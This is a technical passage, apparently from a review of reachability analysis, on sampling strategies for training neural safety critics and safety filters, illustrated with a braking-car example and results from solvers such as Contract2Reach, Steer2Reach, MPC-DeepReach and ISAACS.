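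The paper proves why this search can expose an overconfident region. Suppose the network's value never exceeds the margin but is too high by b at some state. Then the violations along the trajectory produced by the network's own control must add up to at least b, even if the predicted sign doesn't change anywhere. The search can still miss these violations because they may be concentrated in a small part of that trajectory.

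In the same paper, the violation rate on two million held-out configurations was 0.079% with the search and 0.216% without it. Training on more points without the search gave 0.161%, so most of the gain came from how the points were chosen, not how many there were. These rates measure violations of the equation, not false-safe states. Someone with a resettable simulator but no equations could instead look for large one-step errors at random states, trying enough actions at each state to estimate the maximum in the recursion.

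### Choosing states that are uncertain and near zero

Statisticians call the task of finding where an unknown function crosses a threshold level-set estimation. Work on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses its own training examples, offers a rule that combines closeness to the threshold with uncertainty. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, introduced it as the straddle score:

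straddle(s) = 1.96 σ(s) − |μ(s) − h|

Here μ(s) is the model's prediction, σ(s) is the standard deviation of its uncertainty and h is the threshold, which is zero for a safety critic. The algorithm draws candidates at random, computes the score for each and measures the function at the highest-scoring one. A negative score means the threshold lies outside the model's 95% interval for that state.

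For a safety critic, μ can be the average prediction of an ensemble and σ the spread between its members. Some invented values for the braking car show how the rule behaves:

| State | Predicted value μ | Spread σ | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car on a well-sampled part of the boundary | 0.2 m | 0.05 m | −0.1 |
| Fast car near the boundary, few data | 3 m | 2 m | 0.9 |
| Car far from the wall, few data | 20 m | 2 m | −16.1 |
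| Fast car just before the unlearned speed bump | 5 m | 0.5 m | −4.0 |

Rejection with a 0.5 m band would keep only the first state, where the critic has little left to learn. The straddle rule ranks the second state highest but still misses the speed bump, because the critics' predictions are too similar there. Their spread would have to exceed about 2.6 m for the score to become positive.

Bryan and colleagues' experiments show why closeness to the threshold is not enough for choosing queries. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides its own uncertainty, to locate the zero level of a wavy function of two variables. The straddle rule classified 99% of test points correctly after 106 queries on average, compared with 207 for choosing the most uncertain points regardless of their value and 617 for random choice. A rule that always chose the point whose class was most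 in doubt did not reach that accuracy within 10,000 queries, because it kept querying boundary points it had already found. On a four-variable function, that rule needed about 6,100 queries to reach 95%, hardly fewer than random choice, while the straddle rule needed 1,265.

Considering fewer candidates did little harm. When Bryan and colleagues cut the number of candidates per query from 1,000 to 31, the straddle rule needed 123 queries instead of 106 on the two-variable function. They also warn that the rule can oversample the edges of the domain, where uncertainty tends to be high.

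Gotovos and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, developed a related algorithm with a stopping rule and a guarantee. For each state it keeps a confidence interval C(s), which can only shrink as measurements arrive. Once the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, apart from a small tolerance, the algorithm classifies the state and stops considering it. Among the remaining states, it measures the one with the greatest ambiguity:

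ambiguity(s) = min{ max C(s) − h, h − min C(s) }

The ambiguity is how far the interval extends past the threshold on its shorter side. If the interval is μ ± 1.96σ, the ambiguity equals the straddle score. The guarantee requires much wider intervals. With 10,000 candidate states and a 5% allowed chance of error, they start at about five standard deviations on each side and widen to about 6.6 by the hundredth query.

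The wider intervals may matter more for the proof than in practice. *Robust Transfer Learning for Active Level Set Estimation* (2024) notes that the two rules often perform similarly, and that the straddle rule works on a continuous domain, whereas Gotovos and colleagues' algorithm needs a fixed list of points. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) draws the interval's width at random for each query. The width doesn't have to grow with the number of queries, and it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations about one time in seven, which gives more weight to poorly known states on those queries.

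### When the labels are bootstrapped

All these methods assume that each query measures the function, perhaps with random noise. In *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020), for example, a robot uses the straddle rule to choose which skill settings to try, and labels each one by carrying out the skill. A bootstrapped label differs because it depends on the critic's own estimate at the next state.

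Such a label may correct only a small part of the critic's error, as the last state in the bisection example shows. The critic outputs −0.15 m at 9.75 m and 11.13 m/s, but the true value is −2.6 m. After 0.1 s of full braking, the critic's estimate is −0.37 m, so an undiscounted one-step target lowers the value by only 0.22 m, or about 9% of the error. A rollout that records the impact and continues measuring past the wall would give −2.6 m at once.

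Extra samples on the predicted boundary can't speed this up much while the values nearer the wall are still wrong. The sampler also has to supply states between the boundary and the failure, so it makes sense to keep visited states in the mixture. An untrained reinforcement-learning critic also has arbitrary zero crossings, which makes its predicted boundary unreliable early in training. Training could start with uniform states and states near the constraint edge, then raise the share of boundary samples later. This schedule would follow Contract2Reach's order, but it is untested.

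Bootstrapped labels also undermine the uncertainty estimate. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out that uncertainty in a Gaussian process with fixed settings depends only on where the queries were, not on the values they returned. A wrong label therefore reduces σ as much as a correct one, and the straddle rule then samples elsewhere. Shared training targets can shrink an ensemble's spread in the same way. Gotovos and colleagues' guarantee does not cover bootstrapped labels, because it assumes independent noise around the true function, and bootstrapping errors at neighbouring states tend to have the same sign.

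Contract2Reach is partly protected because it combines two targets. The first uses a 0.02 s lookahead and gives the current slice's prediction a weight of 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The second follows a rollout for up to 0.4 s on the quadrotor, then takes its value from a fixed slice trained earlier, so it does not use the current slice's predictions. On the larger systems, training uses the lower target. Errors in the fixed slices can still pass into the new one.

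With a resettable simulator, the designer can replace some bootstrapped labels with complete rollouts of the fallback policy. A safe stop proves that the starting state is safe in the simulator, but a crash may only mean that the policy is weak. A braking car can take up to 40 control steps to stop or hit the wall, while a one-step target takes one, so it makes sense to reserve complete rollouts for states near the predicted boundary and a random sample of states elsewhere.

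### Results with and without boundary sampling

Lee and colleagues tested Contract2Reach on a drone that moves vertically and must stay between the floor and a ceiling 3 m above it, and on a 13-variable quadrotor that must avoid a vertical cylinder. The table shows each solver's results at the learning rate that gave it the highest IoU. Only the vertically moving drone has a reference boundary, computed on a grid.

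| Solver | Drone IoU | Drone false-safe | Drone boundary distance | Quadrotor IoU | Quadrotor false-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract2Reach | 0.996 | 0.06% | 0.023 | 0.993 | 0.24% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.974 | 1.41% | 0.061 | 0.998 | 0.14% |
| Park and Tu's solver | 0.953 | 2.58% | 0.080 | 0.950 | 0.20% |
| DeepReach | 0.186 | 81.38% | 1.953 | 0.929 | 3.71% |

Lee and colleagues set the near-boundary share to zero for the drone, so boundary sampling can't have caused Contract2Reach's good results on that system. Contract2Reach found a very thin safe region that appears when the drone's thrust is too weak to counter gravity, while MPC-DeepReach missed it at four of five learning rates. The time slices, the training targets and a loss that emphasises the largest errors are all possible explanations.

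The sampler was active for the quadrotor, where Contract2Reach performed slightly worse than MPC-DeepReach. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to MPC-DeepReach's extra training stage to suppress false-safe errors. The gap is too small to support a firm conclusion, because the paper's figures conflict. The IoU listed as Contract2Reach's best, 0.993, is below the reported average of 0.995 across learning rates. Contract2Reach clearly beat plain DeepReach, but the two differ in much more than sampling. The same is true of the 40-variable publisher–subscriber system, where the sampler was also active.

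An ablation that removes only the sampler could isolate its effect. The paper's appendix, "Additional Results and Ablation Studies", compares learning rates and slices of the state space but includes no run without the sampler. None of the works discussed here reports such a test for a critic trained by reinforcement learning either.

A simple test would train the same critic with the boundary share at 0% and at 42%, using visited and uniform states in place of the boundary states in the 0% run and keeping simulator steps and network updates equal. Running each setting with several seeds would show whether any difference exceeds chance. False-safe rates inside the boundary band would show whether the sampler refines the boundary, and adding an isolated hazard like the speed bump would show whether the sampler makes missed regions more likely.

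## Sampling along trajectories that barely stay safe

A designer who knows the equations of motion can calculate the boundary instead of relying on a partly trained critic to locate it. Much of the boundary consists of trajectories that only just avoid failure, and the designer can trace these backwards in time from the constraint edge. Dallas and colleagues use these traces to choose training states for their racing car. Two other equation-based solvers also use trajectories but need less theory. Steer2Reach follows the controls that its network currently selects, while MPC-DeepReach searches for good controls in simulation.

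### Touching the edge without crossing it

If a car on the safe-set boundary brakes fully, it comes to rest at the face of the wall, where its margin stops falling. Similarly, in any system that can't change its velocity instantly, a trajectory that barely avoids failure touches the constraint edge tangentially. A racing car, for example, is travelling parallel to the edge of the track when it gets there.

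De Doná and Lévine (2013), in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, prove this property and divide the boundary into two parts. One part lies on the constraint edge, at states where the system can still turn back or move along the edge. The other, which they call the barrier, consists of trajectories that end by touching the constraint edge tangentially. From a state on the barrier, no control can take the system into the interior of the safe set before it reaches the edge. The designer already knows where the constraint edge is, so a sampler only has to find the barrier.

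Dallas and colleagues derive the same condition from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of equations that every optimal trajectory must satisfy. They consider a system steered to hit the constraint edge as quickly as possible. In the principle's equations, elapsed time has a multiplier of either −1 or 0. If the multiplier is −1, the velocity at contact can't be tangent to the edge. The system was inside the edge until then, so its velocity must point outwards, and no smooth continuation of the control can prevent failure. For a trajectory that barely stays safe, the multiplier must therefore be 0. Elapsed time then no longer affects the problem, and the velocity at contact is tangent to the edge.

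### Tracing the boundary backwards

To follow a trajectory backwards from the point of contact, the designer needs to know which control the system used at each moment. The designer can work this out from the costate, a list p with one number for each state variable. Each number measures how much the margin at contact would change if that variable changed slightly now and the later controls stayed the same. If the costate for speed is −2, for example, an extra metre per second now reduces the margin at contact by 2 m.

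Suppose the state x changes at the rate ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control. The trajectory then satisfies three equations:

- State: ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u
- Costate: ṗ = −(∂ẋ/∂x)ᵀ p, where ∂ẋ/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of the motion with respect to the state
- Control: u makes p · g(x)u as large as possible

At the time of contact, T, three terminal conditions also hold:

ℓ(x_T) = 0,  p_T = ∇ℓ(x_T),  p_T · ẋ_T = 0

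Dallas and colleagues draw random states and adjust each by gradient descent until it meets three conditions: the system is on the constraint edge, the costate equals the gradient of the margin, and the velocity is tangent to the edge. They then integrate the state and costate equations backwards.

For the braking car, let a be the deceleration, between 0 and 5 m/s². Distance changes at the rate −v, speed at the rate −a, and the margin is ℓ = d. The trace has four steps:

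1. Contact means d = 0. The margin changes one for one with distance and not at all with speed, so p = (1, 0). The tangency condition becomes −v = 0, which means that the car touches the wall at zero speed.
2. The costate equations keep the distance component at 1. The speed component is −τ at τ seconds before contact.
3. The control must make (−τ) × (−a) = τa as large as possible, so the car brakes fully.
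4. Integrating the motion backwards under full braking gives v = 5τ and d = 2.5τ².

Replacing τ with v/5 gives d = v²/10, the boundary found earlier from the stopping distance. Two seconds before contact, the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. Four seconds before contact, it is 40 m away and moving at 20 m/s. The costate along the trace, (1, −v/5), is also the gradient of the safety value. De Doná and Lévine prove more generally that the costate is perpendicular to the barrier.

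A trace recorded every 0.1 s supplies 40 boundary states between 0 and 20 m/s, whereas random driving gives only one or two states in the band per crossing. The braking car is an unusually easy case, however, because it has a single point of contact and one trace covers the whole boundary. The racing car has eight state variables, and the terminal conditions fix only two of them, its sideways position and its direction of travel. The sampler still has to choose contact points across the other six, and a six-dimensional region is hard to cover.

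### Assumptions and false boundary points

The derivation by Dallas and colleagues makes four assumptions about the trajectory and its point of contact:

- The constraint edge is smooth there, without a corner where two constraints meet.
- The trajectory avoids failure until contact.
- The control can continue smoothly for a short time after contact without causing failure.
- The margin function is continuously differentiable there, and its gradient is not zero.

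Smoothness matters because a system that sets its velocity directly could drive straight at the edge and stop instantly there, so it need not meet the edge tangentially. Corners are less of an obstacle in principle, since De Doná and Lévine extend the tangency condition to several constraints.

The simplest formula for the control also requires g(x) to be invertible, which rules out systems with fewer controls than state variables, including both cars. Dallas and colleagues handle these systems with a software library called ChReach. The racing car's steering angle and torque are also state variables with their own limits. Treating those limits as safety constraints would complicate the theory, so the researchers rewrite the equations of motion to stop both variables at their limits.

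The terminal conditions can still admit false boundary points. For example, a car moving parallel to the track's edge but curving outwards satisfies them, yet it leaves the track an instant later. Its path touches the edge from outside, so the car was also off the track an instant earlier. A designer can therefore reject any contact point whose backward trace immediately enters the failure set.

Traces can also leave the safe-set boundary if they run too far back. When a steered car heads for a round obstacle, one boundary trajectory turns hard left and just touches the obstacle, while another turns hard right. Traced backwards, the two cross in front of the obstacle, and beyond the crossing each passes through states that the opposite turn would keep safe. In a two-variable example by De Doná and Lévine, the traces cross at a margin of 2/3. Half a time unit further back, a state on one trace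 has a true safety value of about 0.92 instead of zero.

An equation-based solver needs no labels, so such a state is only a wasted sample. But a designer who labeled the traced states V = 0 and used them as training examples would be training on wrong labels.

### The racing-car experiment

Dallas and colleagues tested the sampler on an oval track with 20 m straights and turns of 12 m radius. The car failed if it strayed more than 3 m from the centreline. They trained all the networks with DeepReach, using four different seeds for each setting. The interior of the safe set supplied 40% of the training states. The other 60% were boundary samples, either from the traces or from a baseline that sampled uniformly near the constraint edge. They shifted the boundary samples sideways at random by up to 10 cm to get states on both sides of the boundary.

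The table shows the average IoU with the safe set of a reference network:

| Hidden layers | Training epochs | Traced trajectories | Uniform near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

At 30,000 epochs, the traces also cut the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30 with two layers and from 0.50 to 0.45 with three. The gap narrowed with longer training, and failure rates fell as low as 0.08. The paper does not give the denominator for these rates, so they cannot be compared with the false-safe rates in other studies.

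Adding more samples of the same kind did not help the baseline. At 50,000 epochs, increasing its dataset from 45,000 to 60,000 states left the two-layer network's IoU at about 0.5. The three-layer network's IoU fell from 0.63 to 0.57, but this change was smaller than the variation between seeds. The baseline was evidently limited by where its samples were, at least within this training budget.

The traces also helped over longer horizons. With three layers and 70,000 epochs, they reduced the failure rate from 0.35 to 0.16 when the car had to stay on the track for 4.5 s, and from 0.47 to 0.36 for 6 s. A longer horizon lets the boundary move farther from the constraint edge, so samples near the edge become less informative. The failure rate of 0.36 at 6 s is still far too high for a safety filter.

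Sampling near the constraint edge is a weak baseline for a system with this much momentum. In the braking example, a state 10 cm from the wall at 20 m/s has a safety value of −39.9 m, and sampling there gives little information about a boundary 40 m away. The experiment shows that traced states are better than states near the constraint edge, but it does not compare them with uniform samples from the whole state space or with bisection around the critic's zero crossing.

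The reference is also uncertain, because it is another DeepReach network, with three layers and trained with 110,000 samples and 300,000 epochs. The best test network had an IoU of only 0.75 with it, and the comparison does not show which of the two was closer to the truth. The paper does not say how the reference network's boundary samples were chosen, and that choice could favour one method.

A learned filter also ran on a real car with a human driver. The car stayed on the track, and the filter slowed it from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the start of the turns. In a simulation of one turn, the driver's unfiltered commands took the car off the track. This shows that the learned value can work on hardware, but no run used a filter trained on the baseline's samples.

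### Following the critic's own controls

Park and Tu avoid the costate calculation in their solver, Steer2Reach. In each training round, the solver draws 512 starting states uniformly and simulates a trajectory from each, using the control that the current network rates best. If the system has an opponent, as in pursuit and evasion, the opponent also uses the action that the network rates best for it. A little noise spreads the trajectories out:

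x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · f(x_k, u_k) + σ√Δt · ξ_k

Here f gives the rate of change of the state, Δt is the time step and ξ_k is a random vector from a standard normal distribution. Park and Tu set σ to 0.01 and use 50 steps per trajectory. The solver then picks 4,096 of the simulated states at random and trains the network to satisfy the reachability equation at those states. As the network's controls improve during training, the trajectories change too.

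The value at any state depends on the states that follow it under the best control, and Steer2Reach helps by training the network on those states. This does not necessarily put more samples near the boundary. Full braking leaves the car's safety value unchanged, so if 1.9% of starting states lie within 0.5 m of the boundary, then 1.9% of the states along the trajectories do too.

Park and Tu compared it with three alternatives. The simplest drew training states uniformly. Residual-based sampling drew candidates uniformly, measured how badly the network violated the equation at each, and gave each candidate the weight

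violation / average violation + 1

A state with nine times the average violation is therefore five times as likely to be chosen as an average one, while a state with no violation still has half the average state's chance. MPC-DeepReach was the third alternative. The table gives the average IoU over three seeds, measured against the states that each learned controller actually kept safe:

| System | State variables | Uniform | Residual-based | Steer2Reach | MPC-DeepReach |
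|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit and evasion | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Publisher–subscriber | 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first three methods used the same network design and a matched number of training states, so the differences between them come mainly from how they chose those states. This makes the comparison unusually direct evidence that sampling matters, at least for equation-based solvers. Steer2Reach had the highest average of the three on every system, although its lead on the racing car was smaller than the variation between seeds. MPC-DeepReach also differs in its network, loss and training stages, so its scores don't isolate the effect of sampling.

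Park and Tu varied the publisher–subscriber system from 2 to 500 variables and found that Steer2Reach's advantage over uniform sampling grew with the number of variables. The best noise level depended on the system, and smaller time steps did not always reduce the error. They also tested a network design that prevents the safety value from exceeding the margin. It often helped, but much less than changing the sampling method.

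On the 40-variable system, Steer2Reach's values had an average relative error of 0.10, compared with 0.57 for MPC-DeepReach, but the two had nearly the same IoU. Lee and colleagues' boundary measures showed, for both solvers on this system, that accurate values on average don't guarantee an accurate boundary.

### Why Steer2Reach failed on the racing car

Park and Tu suspect that inaccurate simulation caused the poor result on the racing car. The car's equations of motion change form at 0.5 m/s, and above that speed they contain terms proportional to 1/v and 1/v². A 1/v² term is 256 times as large at 0.5 m/s as at 8 m/s, so a time step that works at high speed can produce large errors at low speed. The simulated trajectories often became unstable and strayed from those of the real system.

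These errors matter more for Steer2Reach than for MPC-DeepReach. Steer2Reach trains on the states its trajectories visit, so a bad trajectory moves the training data to the wrong part of the state space. MPC-DeepReach uses trajectories mainly to calculate labels, and Park and Tu argue that small label errors do less harm.

They tried three ways of keeping stray states within the permitted range, and none restored performance:

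- Clipping moved stray states back to the nearest limit after the simulation, which piled up samples at the limits.
- Bounding moved them back during the simulation, with the same effect.
- Filtering discarded them, which removed mostly late states. If a trajectory leaves the range after 20 of its 50 steps and doesn't return, only the first 20 steps remain, and the network gets too little data about what happens later.

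Inaccurate trajectories can't be the whole explanation, because uniform sampling simulates none and scored no better. The car's equations are evidently hard for these solvers wherever they sample. Residual-based sampling may have done even worse because it concentrates on states where the network violates the equation by a large amount. Near 0.5 m/s the equation's terms are so large that a small error in the network can produce a large violation, so the sampler may have drawn many of its samples there, whether or not the boundary was nearby. Park and Tu do not test this explanation.

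The errors were mostly optimistic, meaning that the networks accepted states their controllers did not keep safe. Park and Tu report a score they call precision, but the formula they print is for recall, the share of truly safe states that the network accepts. Their description fits precision, the share of accepted states that stayed safe. The racing-car scores are 0.71 for uniform sampling, 0.42 for residual-based sampling, 0.75 for Steer2Reach and 0.98 for MPC-DeepReach. If these are precision scores, then together with the other scores they imply that the first three networks each accepted 93–94% of all states, although their controllers kept only 67%, 40% and 72% safe. MPC-DeepReach accepted about 82% and kept about 82% safe.

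### Labels from planned trajectories

MPC-DeepReach, from *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, gets its labels from model predictive control (MPC). The solver simulates many candidate control sequences from a state and uses the best one to estimate the state's value.

Suppose the braking car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where the true value is 2 m. If the hardest-braking of ten candidate plans uses 91% of full power, the car stops after 11 m and the label is 1 m. If one of the plans uses 99%, the label rises to 1.9 m. A complete and accurate simulation can't give a label above the true value, because no plan does better than the best possible control. A poor search therefore makes the label too cautious, whereas missing data usually make a critic too optimistic.

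Training has three stages, which Park and Tu summarise:

1. The network learns to reproduce the labels.
2. It trains on the labels and the reachability equation together, starting with short horizons and lengthening them. The solver periodically rebuilds the labels using the current network, so they can inherit some of its errors.
3. A final stage gives extra weight to false-safe errors, in which the network predicts safety but the label says failure.

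The last stage corrects a weakness of the usual DeepReach loss. *ConDR* (2026) points out that this loss penalises violations in both directions equally, so it does not favour cautious errors over dangerous ones. Park and Tu think this stage may explain part of MPC-DeepReach's advantage on safety scores, but they did not run MPC-DeepReach without it.

The labels also make training slower. Training for the racing car took 306 minutes with MPC-DeepReach, 106 with Steer2Reach and 47 with uniform sampling. Contract2Reach, Lee and colleagues' solver, reduces the computation needed for labels by simulating one trajectory under the network's preferred controls instead of searching for a plan at each state, so the quality of its labels depends on the quality of those controls.

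### Without the equations of motion

The sampler of Dallas and colleagues is the hardest of these methods to transfer to a critic trained on transitions. It needs derivatives of the equations of motion and has to run those equations backwards in time, and an ordinary simulator supports neither. A learned model could supply the derivatives, but its errors would shift the calculated boundary.

Searching the replay buffer for near misses is a poor substitute for sampling these trajectories. A car that approaches the wall at 1 m/s and stops 10 cm short has had a near miss, but when it was 20 m away its safety value was 19.9 m, far from the boundary. The states leading up to a near miss lie near the boundary only if the car was already braking about as hard as it could.

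Steer2Reach is closer to what a reinforcement-learning agent already does when it trains on its fallback policy's own trajectories with some exploration noise. To match the method better, the designer would start those trajectories from states spread over the whole domain and keep the noise small, since large random changes in control quickly take the system away from the boundary. A simulator that ends an episode whenever the system leaves a permitted range can introduce the same bias as filtering, because it also removes late states.

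Planned labels are easier to transfer because the planner only has to run a simulator forward from a chosen state. Ten plans of 40 steps each take 400 simulator steps per label, so planned labels need even more computation than complete rollouts of the fallback policy. The labels are conservative only if the simulator reproduces failures correctly, and a learned world model may not do so for crashes missing from its data.

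The extra penalty on false-safe errors requires no knowledge of the dynamics, but it requires labels that are negative where failure is unavoidable. If a bootstrapped target is wrongly positive, the critic's prediction can match it and leave no error to penalise, so the penalty is more useful with labels from complete rollouts or plans.

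## Starting training episodes close to failure

Many simulators that can't trace the boundary backwards can still start an episode from any state, so someone training a critic on rollouts can choose starts that bring the system close to the boundary. In a driving task, one good start can supply dozens of useful transitions if the car brakes fully.

The simplest method is to draw starting states uniformly from the state space. Few of them land near the braking car's boundary, and the unsafe ones have an average safety value of −12 m. A network needs few examples to learn that a car can't stop from 20 m/s in one metre, so starts far from the boundary help little in locating it.

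Uniform starts are less practical when most combinations of the state variables are physically impossible. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints to move objects between its fingers without dropping them. Uniform sampling would have produced many object poses that no grasp could hold, so they generated about 500,000 grasps per object and discarded the 9–16% in which the hand and the object overlapped. Each training episode began from one of the remaining grasps, chosen at random, with the wrist at a random angle.

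Starting an episode in a state the system could never reach can distort the network's value estimates for states it does reach. If two bodies overlap at the start, for example, the simulator may force them apart violently and record a failure that could never occur in operation. The network may then lower its values for similar reachable states. The true values of those states do not change, because a state's safety value depends only on what happens next.

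### Rewinding from a crash

Restarting from stored states avoids this problem because the system has already visited those states. After a crash, the trainer goes back k steps in the recording and begins a new episode there. The right k depends on how the car was driven before the crash. The table compares two cars that hit the wall at 4 m/s, one after full braking and one after coasting, with states recorded every 0.1 s.

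| Steps before impact | Full braking: state | True value | Coasting: state | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m, 4 m/s | −1.6 m | 0 m, 4 m/s | −1.6 m |
| 2 | 0.9 m, 5 m/s | −1.6 m | 0.8 m, 4 m/s | −0.8 m |
| 4 | 2 m, 6 m/s | −1.6 m | 1.6 m, 4 m/s | 0 m |
| 10 | 6.5 m, 9 m/s | −1.6 m | 4 m, 4 m/s | 2.4 m |
| 20 | 18 m, 14 m/s | −1.6 m | 8 m, 4 m/s | 6.4 m |

A fully braked car that hits the wall at speed u was at d = 0.1uk + 0.025k² and v = u + 0.5k when it was k steps from impact. Substituting these into d − v²/10 gives −u²/10 for every k. Full braking is the best available control, so it keeps the safety value constant, and rewinding only leads to earlier states from which the crash was already unavoidable. These starts give the critic negative examples at many speeds but no examples from the safe side of the boundary.

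Coasting lowers the safety value at every step, so rewinding raises it. For a car that coasts into the wall at u m/s, the value k steps before impact is 0.1uk − u²/10, which reaches zero at k = u. The car therefore crosses the safe-set boundary 4 steps before an impact at 4 m/s and 20 steps before one at 20 m/s. A car that braked at half power and hit the wall at 4 m/s crossed the boundary between six and seven steps before impact.

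No fixed k suits all these crashes. Drawing k at random is easy, but a more precise method is to run the fallback policy from stored states and use bisection to find the last one from which it avoids the crash. The true value changes sign only once before a crash, because a system that can no longer avoid failure remains unable to until it fails. With 20 stored states, bisection takes at most five rollouts, and it uses actual outcomes instead of the critic's predictions. It finds where the current fallback policy starts to fail, which comes before the true boundary if that policy is weak.

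Crashes under a good fallback policy are therefore the least useful to rewind. Crashes caused by the task policy, exploration noise or an early version of the fallback policy are more likely to include a crossing of the safe-set boundary. At high speed, the stored states may still skip the band around it, but adding a small random offset to the restart distance fills that gap.

### Moving the starts outwards

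A backward curriculum begins next to a target and moves the starts away from it as training succeeds. Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *BaRC*, developed one for robots that have to reach a goal:

1. Use an approximate model of the dynamics to compute the states from which some control can reach the current starts within a short time.
2. Draw new starts from those states, mix in older starts that the policy has already mastered, and train in the full simulator.
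3. Keep the starts from which the policy usually succeeds. When it succeeds from enough of them, expand the set again.

On a simulated car with five state variables, the policy trained with BaRC learned to reach the goal from more than 95% of the test starts in under 30 rounds, in all five runs. Training without a curriculum achieved almost nothing. An earlier curriculum, which found new starts by taking random actions from old ones, succeeded from 20–40% of the test starts. That curriculum failed completely on a simulated quadrotor because random actions quickly destabilised the aircraft, while BaRC learned the task in four to eight rounds. Each BaRC round took two to three times as long as ordinary training.

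For a safety critic, training episodes would start near the failure set at first, then progressively farther from it. This order suits bootstrapping, as it does in Contract2Reach, because the critic's values closest to failure are roughly right before it uses them in targets for earlier states.

The method needs two changes for this purpose, and Ivanovic and colleagues tested neither. One concerns the set of starts. BaRC's expansion collects states from which some control reaches the target, but a state is unsafe only if every control leads to failure. At 10 m/s, the car could hit the wall within 2 s from as far away as 20 m, but it can avoid a crash from any distance above 10 m. BaRC's larger set is still a good source of starts because it covers both sides of the boundary, but not all of its states should be labeled unsafe.

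The other change is to the test for expanding the set of starting states. Success rate is a poor test when failure is unavoidable from many of them, so the trainer could instead expand the set once the critic's sign matches the outcomes of the fallback policy's rollouts.

### Pushing the system towards failure

A random push at the start of an episode, as in the humanoid study by Chen and colleagues, is easier to set up than a curriculum and doesn't require a model. In their thrown-ball task, the simulator also launched a light ball at the robot's torso every few seconds.

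When the braking car is 15 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, its safety value is 5 m, and a push that adds 2.25 m/s puts it on the boundary. If the size of the push varies uniformly between 0 and 4.5 m/s, about half the episodes start on each side, and 9% start within 0.5 m of the boundary, compared with 1.9% for uniformly sampled starting states. The push has to suit the state, however, because from 45 m away the car can stop from any speed in the example's domain, so no permitted push makes it unsafe.

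An adversary learns which pushes do the most harm. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, trained a controller to stay safe and a second policy to make it fail by choosing disturbances within fixed limits. Their critic learns the value of this contest:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over controls of [ min over disturbances of V(next state) ] }

An adversary therefore changes the boundary as well as the training data. If it could weaken the car's brakes by 10%, the stopping distance would rise from 10 m to 11.1 m at 10 m/s, and from 40 m to 44.4 m at 20 m/s. A trainer who wants the boundary without disturbances can't use these values directly.

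ISAACS draws each episode's starting state from a preset distribution, so the adversary affects only what happens afterwards. To prevent the controller from adapting to a single opponent, the method keeps a leaderboard of past adversaries and usually picks one that has caused many failures. The adversary and critic update more often than the controller, which gives the adversary time to respond to each change in the controller.

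The researchers tested the method on a small simulated car with five state variables and compared it with a grid solution of 91 million cells. Controllers trained against the adversary withstood the worst disturbances much better than controllers trained with random ones. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. Some of the false-unsafe errors may come from the learned controller, which failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states, with errors near the boundary. The critic's targets depend on that controller's actions, so the controller's mistakes lower the target values.

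Even with so few false-safe states, a filter that used the sign of the critic kept the car safe in only 94% of test runs. Raising the filter's threshold from 0 to 0.05 prevented the remaining failures. The runs began from states where the task policy would have failed without help, so they tested the critic close to its boundary.

An adversary can also miss the same dangers as the critic, because it learns to choose disturbances that lower the critic's value. Training therefore does little to steer it towards an unsafe region that the critic rates as safe. The leaderboard partly guards against this because it ranks adversaries by the failures they actually cause. Training still needs uniform starts to find isolated hazards, such as the speed bump in the earlier example.

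Later work makes the adversary more reliable. *MAGICS* (2024) changes the training updates to account for how the critic and the two policies affect one another, and proves that training converges if it begins close enough to a suitable equilibrium. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary see the control input before responding. It then trains the adversary further against saved controllers from several runs, to expose it to a wider range of behaviour.

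Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, while the adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with a filter that adjusts actions gradually, in 38% with a switching filter and in 16% with no filter. They attribute the switching filter's failures to errors in the learned networks, which matter more when the filter intervenes at the last moment. The experiment compares ways of using a critic, so it does not show how much the adversary's data improved the boundary.

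### Whether to end an episode at failure

Episodes that start near the boundary produce many failures, and a simulator that stops at contact records only a slightly negative margin for them, even when the true value is much lower.

Without a discount, the value still has the correct sign, but with one, this loss of depth can move the boundary, because the positive margins recorded before the crash outweigh the small negative one at the end. With γ = 0.99, a speed of 10 m/s and full braking, the value crosses zero at 9.31 m if the recording continues after contact, as the table in the first section showed. If the episode ends at contact, the value is positive at every distance beyond about 7.6 m. A filter that waits until 7.6 m to brake lets the car hit the wall at 4.9 m/s, compared with 2.6 m/s if it brakes at 9.31 m.

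Code reused from ordinary reward learning can introduce a worse error, because it usually sets the value after a terminal state to zero, since there is no more reward to collect. In a safety critic, zero is the boundary. If the last state before the crash is 0.2 m from the wall, its target becomes 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.002 m, which is positive, and no negative value passes back to earlier states. The target should use the margin of the failed state instead. ISAACS avoids the error by storing the next state's margin with every transition.

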